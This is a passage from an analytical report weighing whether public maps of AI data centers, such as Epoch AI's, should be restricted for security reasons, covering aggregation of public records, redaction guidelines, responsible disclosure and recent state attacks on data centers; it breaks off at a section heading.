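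Labels can matter as much as pictures. *Online Maps Reveal Sensitive Information on U.S. Military Bases* (Crowe, 2026) discusses an investigation by Bellingcat, an open-source investigation group. Bellingcat found dozens of labels on Google Maps and similar services that identify what buildings on US bases in the Middle East are for. Crowe comments that the debate should consider whether maps have labels, not only whether services blur their images. Much of what Epoch AI adds to satellite images is labels.

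Some people who want data centers attacked evidently think a map would help. In September 2026 Ukrainian hacktivists published a map of Russian data centers and urged readers to use it against those facilities, as InternetUA's *Українські хакери "полюють" на датацентри РФ* (2026) reported. Their appeal is not evidence that anyone has chosen a target from the map.

The weakness of this argument is that the largest AI data centers are the most famous, so an attacker who wants a well-known target can find one in the news. The ranking is more useful for identifying large sites that get little attention, but it is based on rough estimates, and a site's rank is a poor guide to how much harm its loss would do.

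Removing the ranking would also have a major drawback. Outsiders need capacity figures to compare Huawei's campus with Colossus 2, or to check whether a company has built what it promised. A list of addresses without sizes would be less useful to almost everyone, including attackers.

### Joining harmless records

Aggregation means combining public records that are harmless separately but reveal more together. Officials who handle secrets have long called this the mosaic theory. BDK gives a general example: one document names a site, another states its function, a planning file describes a technical change, and a budget shows when the work will happen. Together they can form a picture that no public body decided to release.

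BDK points out that detectives work the same way. A phone number or a payment means little until an investigator connects it to something else. The union thinks governments overlook this because they consider each document separately when deciding what to publish, while an adversary reads them together.

BDK tested the idea using only public government sources. It deliberately started with a document unrelated to security, a long answer to a parliamentary question about solar panels, energy efficiency and public buildings in one German metropolitan region. The answer already combined information from many agencies and public companies. BDK compared it with planning, environmental and energy records, using freely available AI tools such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6. From these records, BDK could infer how parts of one power grid were connected and which installations were especially important to it.

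The union did not examine how anyone could damage these installations. It also withheld the name of the region, the starting document and the sites, because naming them would have repeated the aggregation it was warning about. That was responsible, but it weakens the case for secrecy, since nobody outside BDK can check how much the test found or whether an ordinary map of the grid would have shown the same thing.

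BDK notes that a large parliamentary inquiry makes government agencies collect scattered data and put it into one format. According to Clean Energy Wire, the Social Democrats have complained that lawmakers from the far-right AfD repeatedly ask for detailed information on energy infrastructure, and that saboteurs could use the published answers. Epoch AI's map also brings scattered data together, but a private organization compiles it.

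The mosaic theory is hard to limit. If a report on solar panels can be the missing piece, so can almost any other record, and an official who wanted to withhold something could always find a combination in which it looked dangerous. BDK proposes a "mosaic check", in which an agency would ask how much more outsiders could work out if it released a document. A hundred-page report might add nothing, while a single official statement linking a name to a building might add a lot. If the document did add something, the agency would weigh the risk and could still publish.

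This is a better test than asking whether a document mentions infrastructure, but it is hard to apply because the agency would have to know everything else that is public. For a data center, that includes satellite images, company announcements and news stories that no agency controls.

### TrendAI's scan

TrendAI's *An Invisible Attack Surface* is a rare example of aggregation that starts from a published map of data centers. TrendAI, which sells cybersecurity, took the coordinates of 1,063 US data centers from Business Insider's map. Its researchers then used a public search engine to look for internet-reachable control devices, the kind that run cooling and power in buildings, listed within a kilometer of a site. They found 73,847 records and, after filtering, counted 6,300 devices. They used only the search engine's existing records and did not probe any devices.

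Besides coordinates, the map gave the year of each site's first permit, which Business Insider had collected for its reporting on the data center boom. TrendAI used these dates to compare sites by age, and found at least one device near 13.1% of the data centers permitted since 2021, but near only 4.9% of those permitted before 2010.

The count of 6,300 devices near data centers is weak evidence that the devices belong to those data centers. The search engine took each device's position from the records of internet providers, which often assign a whole block of addresses to one point in a city. The 6,300 devices are listed at only 82 locations, one of which has 925 of them, and about 92% are listed at 15 points close to city centers. A device listed beside a data center could be in an office building across town, and TrendAI acknowledges that it can't tie devices to particular buildings.

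In TrendAI's table of sites by age, only 100 of the 1,063 data centers, about 9%, had any device listed nearby. The difference between old and new sites could partly reflect which ones happen to be near the points that internet providers use. TrendAI argues that the imprecise locations strengthen its finding, since the devices are at least in the same cities as the data centers. This is unconvincing because office buildings, schools and hospitals in any large city use similar devices. Showing a link with data centers would require comparing these neighborhoods with similar ones that have no data centers.

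Sixteen of the devices are harder to dismiss because their manufacturers specialize in data center equipment, but the scan can't show which data center, if any, they serve. TrendAI also has a reason to make the problem look large, since it earns money when companies buy protection.

The scan shows that combining a public map with another public source is easy, but that the result can be mostly noise. It gives little reason to withdraw the map. Someone looking for poorly protected devices could search a city without it, and the owners would have to take those devices offline whether or not the map stayed public. The same search could help owners find which devices to fix.

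### What AI changes

BDK says an old problem has reached a new scale. Joining records used to take long research, many documents and much expertise. AI tools can match different names for the same installation across documents, compare old and new versions of a plan, and put events in order. BDEW similarly argues that AI can now collect and evaluate information that was always public but hard to find.

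Many transparency rules date from a time when residents went to an office during a limited period to read the plans for a project. The same plans may now stay online permanently, where anyone in the world can search the full text. BDK argues that this is a change in kind, and that lawmakers could hardly have foreseen it when they wrote the rules.

The union's test is weaker evidence on AI than on aggregation. BDK reports that the work took very little time, but it doesn't give the hours or compare the result with what the same people would have found without AI. Detectives are also unlikely to be typical of the people the union worries about. The test makes it plausible that AI saves an experienced investigator a lot of effort, but it doesn't show how much AI would help a beginner.

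If the argument is right, the maps themselves also matter less. Attackers who can ask an AI tool to find and compare permits don't need Epoch AI's map, so closing it would do little to stop them. Supporters of restriction can answer that governments should withhold the records as well, and BDK and BDEW do want to limit them. But that is a far bigger step than taking down a website. For AI data centers, it could affect air permits, building plans and environmental reports, while satellite images and the companies' own announcements would still be available.

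The AI tools that could help a saboteur search public records also help people who check on companies. Epoch AI uses AI to search permits, and a local group with little money could do the same. If governments removed the records, both saboteurs and local groups would lose access to them.

### People with no better source

Tom Brown's defense of open grid data is more convincing for state attackers than for amateurs, who may have no better source than a free map. So restriction could reduce the danger from amateurs even if it did nothing about states. The German coalition weakens its case by including foreign powers among the threats, because restriction would hinder them least.

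Amateurs are also a threat to data centers in the United States. The American Security Project considers attacks there more likely to come from people inside the country than from foreign states. It also reports that protesters and anti-AI groups have already used homemade explosives against data centers.

But an attacker already in the country may not need a national map. People who object to a data center often live near it, have followed the planning dispute, and have watched the building go up. Employees and contractors know far more about a site than any map could show. American Security Project cites industry surveys in which breaches by insiders are five times as frequent as breaches by outsiders. A national map is most useful to an attacker who is willing to travel, has no particular site in mind, and hasn't looked at the news. Such people may exist, but they are a small part of the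 threat that supporters of restriction usually describe.

The argument that amateurs have no source besides published maps is also hard to reconcile with the argument about AI. Amateurs do have another source if AI tools let people with few skills join public records, and if the tools don't, AI hasn't changed much for them. Both arguments can be partly true, because a finished map is still quicker and more reliable than a chatbot's answer. But the map is then only more convenient, and that advantage will shrink as the tools improve.

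Convenience may still matter, since someone acting on impulse might give up if finding a target took an afternoon. Even a small obstacle is worth having if it has no drawbacks. But when a restriction also takes capacity data away from researchers and reporters, its supporters need some reason to think it would stop attackers.

### Why data centers may be a special case

One reason to think that AI data centers need more secrecy than power lines is that they concentrate so much value in one place. At the flat rate Epoch AI uses, a site with 500 megawatts of computing equipment costs about $19 billion. A company can't easily spread that risk across several sites, because training a large model works best when many chips are close together.

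A lost data center is slow to replace. American Security Project says demand for AI computing exceeds supply, so a company that lost a large site might find little to rent elsewhere. New sites need power that often isn't available, and as of May 2026, an estimated 60% of the data center capacity planned for 2027 was stalled. Full backup would mean duplicating the power supply, the cooling and the AI chips themselves.

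More people also depend on these data centers than a few years ago. American Security Project counts over 440 uses of AI in the US public sector whose output is the main basis for decisions that significantly affect citizens or national security. Hostility is growing too, in the US and abroad. In March 2026 Iran struck three Amazon data centers in the Gulf, which American Security Project calls the first publicly confirmed military attack on data centers capable of running AI. Among surveyed professionals, 61% name physical security as a leading threat to US data centers, up from 40% in 2024.

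These are good reasons to protect the sites but weaker reasons to hide them. A company that spends $19 billion on a campus can afford guards, fences and cameras, while a grid operator can't guard hundreds of kilometers of line. An attack can also cost the owner a lot without doing the public much harm. The attack in Berlin left homes without heat in freezing weather, whereas losing a site used for training might mainly delay a company's next model. Losing a site that runs AI for hospitals or emergency services would be more serious, but the public maps often don't show which sites those are.

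Even in Germany, public information is only part of the problem. Bundesakademie für Sicherheitspolitik (2026), a paper from the federal government's security academy, describes missing backups and weak physical protection in the power supply, and adds that public information makes matters worse. Better backups would help against attackers with or without a map, and against storms.

Secrecy might also add to the hostility, because residents who learn late about a data center's owner, water use or turbines have one more reason to distrust it. CircleID's *Data Centers Can Profitably Clean Up Their Act* suggests that, as opposition grows, developers could do better commercially by being open with communities than by keeping secrets. Openness could reduce anger among neighbors, though it wouldn't win over a committed saboteur.

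### What secrecy would protect

The most serious objection to restriction is that it would protect companies from scrutiny as well as from attack. BDEW, for example, wants permit offices to withhold information that could make an attack easier, and it wants the same information exempt from requests under freedom-of-information and environmental-information laws. Otherwise, it argues, anyone could request what the permit office had just blacked out. The exemption is logical if the information is dangerous, but it also removes the second way an outsider could find out that the permit office had made a mistake.

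BDEW goes further, saying that the law shouldn't demand so much proof of danger that the protection becomes useless in practice, and that the company's security reasons may also have to stay secret. A resident could then see neither the blacked-out information nor the reasons for withholding it. BDEW says the core of public participation should survive, but it would be hard to challenge a decision without knowing what it was based on.

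Facts about AI data centers that could help an attacker are often also useful to the public. A list of generators, for example, shows both how a site gets its power and what it emits into the air. The full number of turbines at Southaven came from regulators' records. Under rules like BDEW's, the company could have tried to keep those records secret as details of its power supply. The US Justice Department has already cited national security in asking a court to dismiss the lawsuit over those turbines.

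Companies would also have reasons unrelated to sabotage to use such rules. BDEW, for example, objects to a planned expansion of reporting duties in telecommunications partly on the grounds that it would cause more bureaucracy. That may well be true, but a regulator would need to separate such reasons from concerns about sabotage.

Governments can also stretch a security exception beyond security. Alongside its infrastructure measures, Berlin's state government proposed letting itself withhold information when it expected a legal dispute. The Green politician Vasili Franco feared that this could cover almost any public tender, since a lawsuit might always follow. The government replied that the exception was limited because it would have to justify each refusal. heise online's *Missing Link* questions what the exception has to do with protecting infrastructure.

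Germany's information commissioners, whose job includes defending access to public records, rejected making secrecy the rule. IFK's *Informationsfreiheitsbeauftragte* (2026) argues that existing laws already let officials withhold information that would endanger public safety, and that any new limits need a factual justification. Manuel Atug of AG KRITIS, a group of infrastructure security experts, says transparency duties also protect against accidents, according to heise online's *Security First*.

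The commissioners are right about where the burden lies, but their point doesn't settle what should happen to private maps. Freedom-of-information laws govern what public bodies release, not what Epoch AI may publish after reading the permits and buying the images. BDK's president, Dirk Peglow, says that whatever democratic control requires must stay public. Few defenders of the maps would disagree, but they would ask who decides what it requires, since the officials who would have made that decision in Memphis were wrong about how many turbines were running.

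## The case for publishing with parts withheld

Most people in this dispute would publish some things and withhold others. Brown defends open grid maps but would keep camera positions and cable routes private. Industry groups that want more secrecy would also keep some information public. A German draft law would require grid operators to publish a monthly updated map of their spare connection capacity. BDEW's *Vorschläge zur Neubewertung von Transparenzpflichten* (2026) proposes making such information less precise in space and time. FNB Gas, the association of Germany's long-distance gas network operators, wants graded transparency instead of blanket duties to publish.

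All of these are forms of redaction, which means withholding, blurring, coarsening or delaying part of a publication. Publishers who compromise this way need a rule for choosing which parts to redact, and they have come up with quite different ones.

### The 2005 guidelines

By 2005 some American organizations had cut off access to their maps without assessing the risk or what the public would lose. The Federal Geographic Data Committee's *Guidelines for Providing Appropriate Access to Geospatial Data* (2005) gave them a standard way to decide whether to restrict access. The committee coordinates mapping among US federal agencies, but it wrote the guidelines for any organization that makes data about places on the earth. The guidelines create no new legal powers, so a private mapmaker like Epoch AI could adopt them.

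They take the form of a decision tree with eight questions:

1. Did your organization make the data?
2. Would the data help someone choose a target or plan an attack?
3. Is the information unique to these data?
4. Do the security costs of publishing outweigh the benefits to society?
5. Would a changed version reduce the risk and still serve the public?
6. Do you have the authority to change the data?
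7. Do you have the authority to restrict access to the data?
8. If you don't, will someone who does give permission?

Withholding anything takes a yes to questions 2, 3 and 4. A single no means that the organization should publish.

An organization that got its data from someone else should follow that source's instructions, and may assume there are no restrictions if it received none. Epoch AI only partly fits this description, because it buys images and reads permits but makes the estimates itself. For datasets derived from other data, the committee recommends going through the questions again and consulting the owners of any sensitive source material.

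The question about attackers covers both target selection and attack planning. The committee worries about specific and timely details, such as engineering plans, security measures, the timing of activities, and how important one installation is to a larger system. It doesn't consider a facility's existence, location or general layout sensitive, and it adds that the facts recorded about a place are often more sensitive than its position. By this standard, a mapmaker can publish an AI data center's location and outside layout but should be wary of publishing its guards' routines. Power and cooling capacity is harder to classify because it is one of the best public clues to a site's importance.

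Uniqueness is the degree to which information is unavailable from other sources. The committee sees no justification for withholding information that people can easily observe or look up, since doing so would be unlikely to make anyone safer. Its broad definition of open sources includes old maps and photographs, as well as material that costs money, such as satellite images that any customer can buy.

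Judging whether information is unique is the weakest part of the procedure when applied to AI data centers. Much of the information in Epoch AI's map is available elsewhere, but not already collected and ranked. The committee acknowledges that combined datasets "present special challenges" but doesn't explain how to judge whether a combination is unique.

The uniqueness test also becomes more permissive as AI improves. If a chatbot can match a permit to a satellite image in minutes, little of what an analyst works out from public records is still unique, so the guidelines would let her publish most of it. BDK, the German detectives' union, concludes from the same change that governments should release less.

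To illustrate how to weigh costs and benefits, the committee compares two chemical stores, one holding 50,000 pounds of a hazardous chemical and the other 20 pounds. An attacker would prefer the larger one, but its neighbors also have more reason to want to know the amount. The committee asks whether it would be enough to tell them that the chemical is there without saying how much, and leaves the question open. That would not have been enough in Memphis, where everyone knew that xAI had turbines and the dispute was about how many.

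The committee also warns that police and security agencies, although they can judge how likely an attack is, tend to overestimate the risk from maps and seldom know what other sources exist. The benefits of publishing are easy to underestimate because they are spread across many outside users, who may gain more from the data than the organization that produced it.

If the costs outweigh the benefits, the organization should first try changing the data. It can remove a field, give totals in place of individual figures, lower the resolution of an image, or replace an exact point with a larger area of random shape. It should tell users about the change and must never insert false information. It then asks the same questions about the changed data to see whether the risk remains. However, a visible alteration can draw attention to the spot, as map companies have found when blurring images.

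Restricting access is the last resort. An organization might give the data only to emergency services, groups such as the Red Cross, or people who identify themselves. If it lacks the authority to restrict the data and can't get permission, the data stay public.

The Federal Geographic Data Committee promised to review the guidelines within five years, but its *FGDC Guidelines* page lists them with their original date of June 2005. They hold up fairly well. Their main strength is that they make a publisher consider each detail separately, so one sensitive item is no reason to take down a whole map.

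### OpenStreetMap's rule of what others can check

OpenStreetMap's volunteers also leave things out, but mostly for the sake of accuracy. The OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Verifiability* requires that other mappers be able to check each entry in practice, not just in theory. A road's traffic in cars per hour is measurable, for example, but mappers leave it off because no volunteer can realistically count cars for long enough.

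Buried lines fit this rule badly. The OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Good practice* makes an exception for underground infrastructure when mappers rely on surface markers or on records they have permission to use. The wiki's *Infrastructure* calls for documenting the source as carefully as the line itself. It also excludes telecommunications circuits, the routes that data takes through a network, because nobody can survey them on the ground. The wiki's unfinished guide *Power networks/Guidelines/Power lines* has mappers who lose sight of an overhead power line stop drawing it at the last support they can confirm.

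Volunteers have long disagreed about how far the exception should go. Russ Garrett, who runs Open Infrastructure Map, told the mapping company OpenCage in 2018 that opinions varied on whether underground lines belonged in OpenStreetMap at all. Hernandez Denyer and colleagues propose involving the local community before anyone adds one. The value of withholding these lines also depends on the country. In France, the grid operator RTE published data on its underground cables in 2017, according to OpenStreetMap, so leaving them off the map protects little.

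The resulting map has relatively few hidden connections, which is close to what Brown wants. But the rule is a poor substitute for a security rule, because it allows a camera or an unprotected piece of equipment that anyone can see from the street but excludes a well-founded estimate of a data center's power. The project leaves out some facts to protect people, such as residents' names and the interiors of their homes, but it has no similar exclusion for equipment that is visible and vulnerable.

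### What Epoch AI and the Federation of American Scientists print

*Google Omaha* is a typical entry on Epoch AI's map. It names the town, the owner and a possible user, and estimates the site's computing capacity, power and cost. It also projects that the computing equipment's power will grow from 237 to 395 megawatts by the third quarter of 2028. The entry includes satellite images, and on images like these Epoch AI outlines the cooling equipment, backup generators and substations in different colors.

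The Federation of American Scientists labels similar equipment in its report and prints exact coordinates under the images. The report's discussion of limitations covers accuracy, cost and the difficulty of reading the images, but not misuse.

Epoch AI explains its methods in detail but gives no rule for leaving out information for security reasons. A search found no published security policy covering maps of AI data centers. Epoch AI may well have an internal policy, and its entries don't describe guards or patrols. But readers can't tell whether the team chose to omit these details or never had them.

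Epoch AI could publish a short policy of not commenting on how well a site is protected, removing certain details if an owner gives a good reason, and recording each removal. The policy would also help when a company asks Epoch AI to hide something embarrassing, because the team could point to a rule it had adopted before the dispute.

The map already has a delay, though probably not for security reasons. The newest high-resolution image in the Omaha entry is from May 13, 2026, almost seven months before the map's December update. New images are expensive, and a finished site changes little. The 2005 guidelines treat very recent information as more sensitive than old information, so Epoch AI would lose almost nothing by making the delay a policy for finished sites. The policy would need an exception for cases like Memphis, where an image from the previous year would have been useless for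 counting turbines.

### How investigators weigh harm to people

Open-source investigators have thought more about what not to publish, mostly because their work can endanger people. Bellingcat's *Notes from the Digital Field* (2023) describes a composite of several real cases, in which a civilian in occupied Ukraine films a Russian convoy from an apartment. Publishing the exact location would let readers check the footage, but it could expose the civilian to reprisals.

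When a member of Bellingcat's staff faces a dilemma like this, an ethics committee of colleagues discusses it until they reach a consensus. They log the decision to guide later cases. Sometimes they decide to show less or not to publish at all.

One of Bellingcat's redactions is a good model for mapmakers. A set of images from 2020 showed the bodies of executed Armenian soldiers. The investigation depended only on where the bodies lay, so Bellingcat obscured them but kept their positions visible, and readers could still check the finding.

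The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations*, a set of professional standards from the UN human rights office (OHCHR) and the University of California, Berkeley, has a related principle called data minimization. Investigators should collect material only if it is necessary for a purpose they can state and proportionate to it. They should also preserve relevant evidence before it disappears and document each step of their work. The protocol also warns that datasets that are anonymous separately can identify a person when combined.

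Data minimization means collecting only the data a purpose requires. A mapmaker could apply the same test to publishing and include only the details readers need to check a claim. An image would then show a cooling tower that Epoch AI uses to estimate power, but would usually leave out entrances and fences.

CheckFirst's *Guidelines for Open Source Intelligence Organisations* (2023) adds that public data can still carry restrictions on research. This is obviously right for a person's home address. It is less clear for a data center, because a building has no right to privacy and the company that owns it may have good reason to expect scrutiny. Rules written to protect witnesses and bystanders could justify far too much secrecy if mapmakers applied them unchanged to corporate buildings.

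Analysts who study nuclear weapons programs face a problem closer to the mapmakers'. Open Nuclear Network's *The Gray Spectrum* reports on a July 2019 workshop that the network and the Stanley Center for Peace and Security held for these analysts. Some participants had worried that their findings could help a country fix problems in its nuclear program. Others had found information that could reveal where troops were. Most of the group said they knew of no resources to help them decide how to handle such findings.

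The participants proposed a code of conduct, a peer review network, and an ombudsman who could investigate complaints. Open Nuclear Network cautions that there is little evidence that codes alone improve behavior, and that reviews take time while analysts are under pressure to publish quickly. The Stanley Center's *Ethics in the Age of OSINT Innocence* (2020) describes one team's plan to have colleagues and trusted outsiders test its analyses before publication. Epoch AI could do this for a few difficult sites each year without slowing the rest of the map.

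### The comparison with software

Computer security has an established practice for handling dangerous findings, called responsible disclosure. Researchers tell those who can fix a weakness before, or instead of, telling the public. A researcher who finds a flaw in a company's program reports it privately to the company and sets a deadline for fixing it, often 90 days. Once the company has sent users a fix, the researcher publishes the details so that others can learn from them. If the company misses the deadline, the researcher may publish anyway.

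The deadline matters because a company that could keep a flaw secret forever would have less reason to spend money fixing it. If a researcher can't reach the company, or if many companies share the flaw, an intermediary such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can pass on the report.

Giving operators 90 days' notice of a weakness before publication would work less well for data centers than for software. Software companies can copy a fix to millions of computers in a day, and publication does much less harm once users have installed it. The owner of a data center might be able to put up a fence within 90 days, but rebuilding a power connection could take far longer, since the owner may need a design, a permit, new equipment and the utility's cooperation. Publishing on day 91 would then expose a site that was still weak. Some features, such as the site's location,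 will never change.

A longer deadline would help with slow repairs but weaken the threat of publication. An analyst who never intends to publish has no deadline to enforce. For serious physical weaknesses, then, responsible disclosure will often mean telling the operator instead of the public.

Another difference is that the operator may be the party under scrutiny. A software company can't remove a flaw from copies that researchers already have, but a data center company with advance notice of a story about unpermitted turbines could switch some of them off before the next thermal image. It could also ask a court to block publication. Analysts can avoid part of this problem by giving the operator advance notice of the weakness but not of the suspected violation.

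It is also unclear who else should get the report, because no neutral body seems to receive reports of physical weaknesses at AI data centers, check them and follow up. A local regulator is the obvious substitute, but in Memphis the health department had decided that the turbines needed no permit.

*The Gray Spectrum* describes an analyst who faced a similar choice after the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011. About 48 hours after the tsunami, she obtained a satellite image of the damaged reactors and thought she might be the only person who had it. The damage looked to her far worse than the Japanese government's evacuation zone implied. Publishing the image could have warned residents and put pressure on the government, but it could also have added to the panic and hindered rescue workers. She had four hours to decide, and she sent the information to contacts in several governments and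 nongovernmental organizations instead of publishing it.

Her solution suits data centers better than a report to the operator alone. No single recipient could bury the information, and the public didn't get the image. But Open Nuclear Network doesn't report what the recipients did with the information, so the case can't show that private warnings work. Her solution also depended on good contacts, which many local groups don't have.

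### An undeclared data center

An invented example shows how these rules would differ in practice. An analyst finds a large AI data center that its owner has described to the county as a warehouse. She estimates from the cooling equipment that the computers use about 200 megawatts. She also notices in a commercial satellite image that part of the site's power connection is exposed, and a permit for nearby work shows that the connection is important to the site. As far as she knows, nobody else has put these facts together.

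Under the 2005 guidelines, she could publish the site's existence, location and general layout. The capacity estimate might help an attacker choose a target, and nobody else has published it, so she would have to weigh the risks and benefits. The county needs to know about a 200-megawatt customer to plan its power supply, so she would probably publish the figure.

The exposed connection is a harder case. Anyone can buy the image, so on a strict reading the information isn't unique and she has no reason to withhold it. But she discovered the link between the image and the permit, and a sensible publisher would count that as new. Readers can learn that the warehouse is a data center without being told about the connection, so she should leave it out and blur that part of the image.

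OpenStreetMap's rule leads to nearly the opposite result. Once volunteers could confirm what the building was, they would draw its outline and mark it as a data center. They would leave out the 200-megawatt figure because it is an estimate, but they could add the connection if it was visible.

Judging by what they publish now, Epoch AI and the Federation of American Scientists would publish the location and the estimate. They might also show the connection in a labeled image as ordinary power equipment, without saying that it was exposed.

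| Rule or practice | Existence and location | Capacity estimate | Exposed connection | Private report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Federal Geographic Data Committee | Publish | Publish if the benefits are greater | Remove or blur | Not required, but the publisher may ask the operator or police for advice |
| OpenStreetMap Wiki | Publish once others can check it | Leave out | Publish if visible | No procedure |
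| Epoch AI and Federation of American Scientists | Publish | Publish | Possibly visible in a labeled image | No published procedure |
| Bellingcat | Probably publish | Probably publish | Ethics committee decides | Ethics committee decides |
| Software disclosure | Publish | Publish | Delay until the repair or the deadline | To the operator at once |

The best course probably combines several of these. The analyst would immediately publish the data center's existence, location, owner and estimated capacity. She would tell the operator and an emergency agency about the connection on the same day, and let each know that the other had been told. She would keep the original image and a record of her decision, as the Berkeley Protocol recommends, but she wouldn't publish the details of the connection when a deadline passed.

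She could also replace the capacity figure with a range of 100 to 300 megawatts. Residents would learn almost as much, because with Epoch AI's usual margin of error, the true figure probably lies between 143 and 280 megawatts. The change wouldn't do much for security, though, since an attacker would still know that the site was large.

This works because the undeclared building and the exposed connection are separate facts. Suppose instead that the owner had built the connection illegally and it endangered people living nearby. The residents would have a strong claim to know about it. The analyst could report the danger to the regulator and publish the legal violation without a detailed image. But if officials did nothing, she would have to choose between warning the residents properly and keeping the weakness quiet, and none of the rules removes that choice. The residents should usually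 come first, because they can't protect themselves from a danger they don't know about.

### Can readers still check the work?

Defenders of full publication object that withholding details makes a finding harder to reproduce. How serious this is depends on which details are withheld. In the invented example, a reader can still buy an image, count the cooling units and recalculate the 200 megawatts even though the power connection is blurred. If the cooling equipment were blurred, readers couldn't check the estimate, and outsiders would find it much harder to catch errors like Epoch AI's confusion of condensers with cooling towers.

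Coarsening the location is a particularly bad tradeoff. If a mapmaker moved every point by up to 5 kilometers in a random direction, the true site would lie within a circle of about 79 square kilometers, where a trained analyst could still easily find a campus as large as tens of football fields. Epoch AI found Amazon sites in Mississippi after reading only which county they were in. Coarsening would mainly hinder people with little skill, including residents and reporters as well as amateur attackers.

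Mapmakers can recover some of the lost trust by showing the full evidence to outside reviewers. They can also publish a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the unredacted file that changes if anyone edits the file. When they release the file later, readers can confirm it is the same one. Neither method lets an ordinary reader check the claim today, and the first depends heavily on who the reviewers are. A private register for governments that have signed an AI agreement would raise the same problem of whom to trust.

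Hernandez Denyer and colleagues accept a similar loss in their plan to record buried connections without the cable's route. Leaving out that detail seems reasonable for a cable that nobody disputes, but it would be a poor way to publish an accusation against a company.

### One careless publisher

Supporters of restriction object that redaction fails if one publisher publishes what everyone else has withheld. The Federal Geographic Data Committee also warned in 2005 that contradictory decisions can cancel each other out, and it advised organizations with similar information to consult one another.

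The risk that an exposed connection becomes public grows quickly with the number of publishers who know about it. If each group independently has a 90% chance of keeping it private, the chance that all of them do is 81% with two groups and about 35% with ten (0.9^10). Real decisions wouldn't be independent, because groups talk to each other and copy each other, but a detail that many people know is still unlikely to stay private for long.

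Publishers also have reasons to release what others withhold. A group that withholds a finding may lose the credit for it to a competitor, and participants in the 2019 workshop said that analysts may already have incentives to publish before checking their work properly. Publishers may also release data after considering the risk. RTE presumably knew the value of its underground cables when it released the data, and decided that openness was worth the risk.

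This objection is strongest for information that is already widespread, such as the location of a famous data center, which the 2005 guidelines would not restrict anyway. The objection is much weaker for a detail that one analyst has just worked out, because her decision may determine whether anyone else learns it. Withholding is therefore most useful for new and specific findings about a site's weaknesses, and mapmakers lose little by leaving them out.

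Publishers may also find it easier to agree on what to withhold about AI data centers than about the power grid. Anyone can map the grid on OpenStreetMap, but few organizations have the money and skill to publish detailed estimates for dozens of AI sites. Epoch AI and its closest counterparts could agree on a short list of details to leave out and a common way to report weaknesses. Hobbyists with satellite images and new mapmakers could ignore the agreement, but it would cover most of the detailed maps that exist now.

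## Whether attackers have relied on public maps

Most large data centers appear on at least one public map, so a data center that is attacked will usually have been mapped already, whether or not the attackers looked at a map. If public maps showed 90% of large sites, attackers who never opened a map would still hit a mapped site about nine times in ten. Finding a damaged building on OpenStreetMap therefore shows only that the attackers could have used the map. Showing that they did requires more direct evidence, such as a confession, a search history or a message containing a link.

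Such direct evidence is public for only one of the cases below, a foiled plot against electrical substations around Baltimore. No comparable evidence is public for the attacks on data centers, although an American who planned to bomb an Amazon site had a list of addresses.

States carried out the most destructive attacks. *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026), by CEOBS, a group that studies the environmental effects of war, cites a conservative count of 27 attacks by October 17, 2026. CEOBS finds the trend in attacks clearest in this year's conflict in the Middle East and in Russia's war against Ukraine.

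### Amazon's data centers in the Gulf

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and Iran launched hundreds of drones and missiles at neighboring countries. Before sunrise the next day, Iranian drones struck two data centers in the United Arab Emirates, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. Both belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing and storage to other companies. A third AWS site, in Bahrain, was damaged the same morning.

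AWS said the strikes damaged the buildings and disrupted their power, according to Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). Fire suppression systems then caused water damage. Customers across the region lost access to banking, payment and food delivery apps, and the UAE sites were still not working normally eleven days later.

AWS said in September that it could not recover data that customers had stored only at two of the sites, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. Most customers had recovered by then, using backups or copying still-accessible data to other regions.

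Iran has not explained how it located the buildings, but state television said the Revolutionary Guard had attacked them "to identify the role of these centres" in enemy military and intelligence work. Just Security's legal analysis, *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, points out that it is unclear how bombing a building would identify its role. It also notes that there was no public information on whether any military used these particular sites, and that US rules generally keep government data inside the United States or on American bases.

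The Bahrain site may not have been a target. AWS said that a drone had landed nearby, and RUSI attributes the damage to debris from a strike on something else. But Iranian state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guard had targeted the site because it supported US operations, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). If RUSI is right, Iran took credit for an accident, which is a good reason to be careful with attackers' own accounts of how they choose targets. Given the doubt about Bahrain, only the two UAE strikes were clearly aimed at data centers.

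An article in The Conversation (2026) suggests that even those two may have been "targets of opportunity or convenience", because commercial data centers are large, fairly fragile and without air defenses of their own. If so, Iran needed to know only that an American company had data centers within range and where they were, not how sites ranked by computing capacity.

Iran could have taken the locations from a public map. Kahn (2026) writes in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that data centers "have an address". But Iran's intelligence services could also have found them through satellite images or people in the target country, and the strikes would have looked the same to outsiders either way. The case shows that a state will attack commercial data centers, but not whether taking down a map would have protected them.

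Iran's later threats also show little sign that it used a detailed map. NDTV's *Why Iran's Drone Strikes On Data Centres Signal A New War Frontier* reports that on March 31 state media named American companies Iran would target, including Microsoft, Google, Apple and Nvidia. Anyone can make such a list from the news. Iran has since threatened particular places too, including the Stargate campus in the UAE, which it showed in a video. NDTV also notes that US or Israeli forces reportedly hit a data center in Tehran in March. Neither country would have needed a map made by volunteers to find it.

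### Russian strikes on Ukraine

Ukrainian government data centers were among Russia's first cruise missile targets in 2022, according to Microsoft reporting cited by CEOBS. In the autumn of 2026, Russia turned to commercial data centers. From late September to October 8, its forces damaged or destroyed data centers belonging to at least eight companies, according to Meduza's *Ukraine hit a data center operated by the Russian tech giant Yandex*. Russia's Defense Ministry called the strikes a "forced digital detox".

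One attack on a residential district of Kyiv on September 25 killed at least three people and injured seven, including a child, according to TechSpot's *Russia targets Ukraine's data centers as attacks disrupt internet access* (2026). Morales (2026) reports in *Russia bombs Ukrainian data centers in latest escalation* that about 100,000 households lost their internet connections and that Ukrainian companies began moving data abroad. Russia said that Ukrainian military intelligence had been using the site, and President Zelensky replied that the target was ordinary life.

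Russia's explanation is not evidence that it picked the building from a public map. Maps like OpenStreetMap may show who operates a data center, but they don't list its secret customers. If Russia believed that military intelligence was inside, the belief must have come from another source, such as intercepted messages or an informant. Russia may also have invented the reason afterwards, in which case the explanation doesn't show how it chose the site.

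### Ukrainian strikes on Russia

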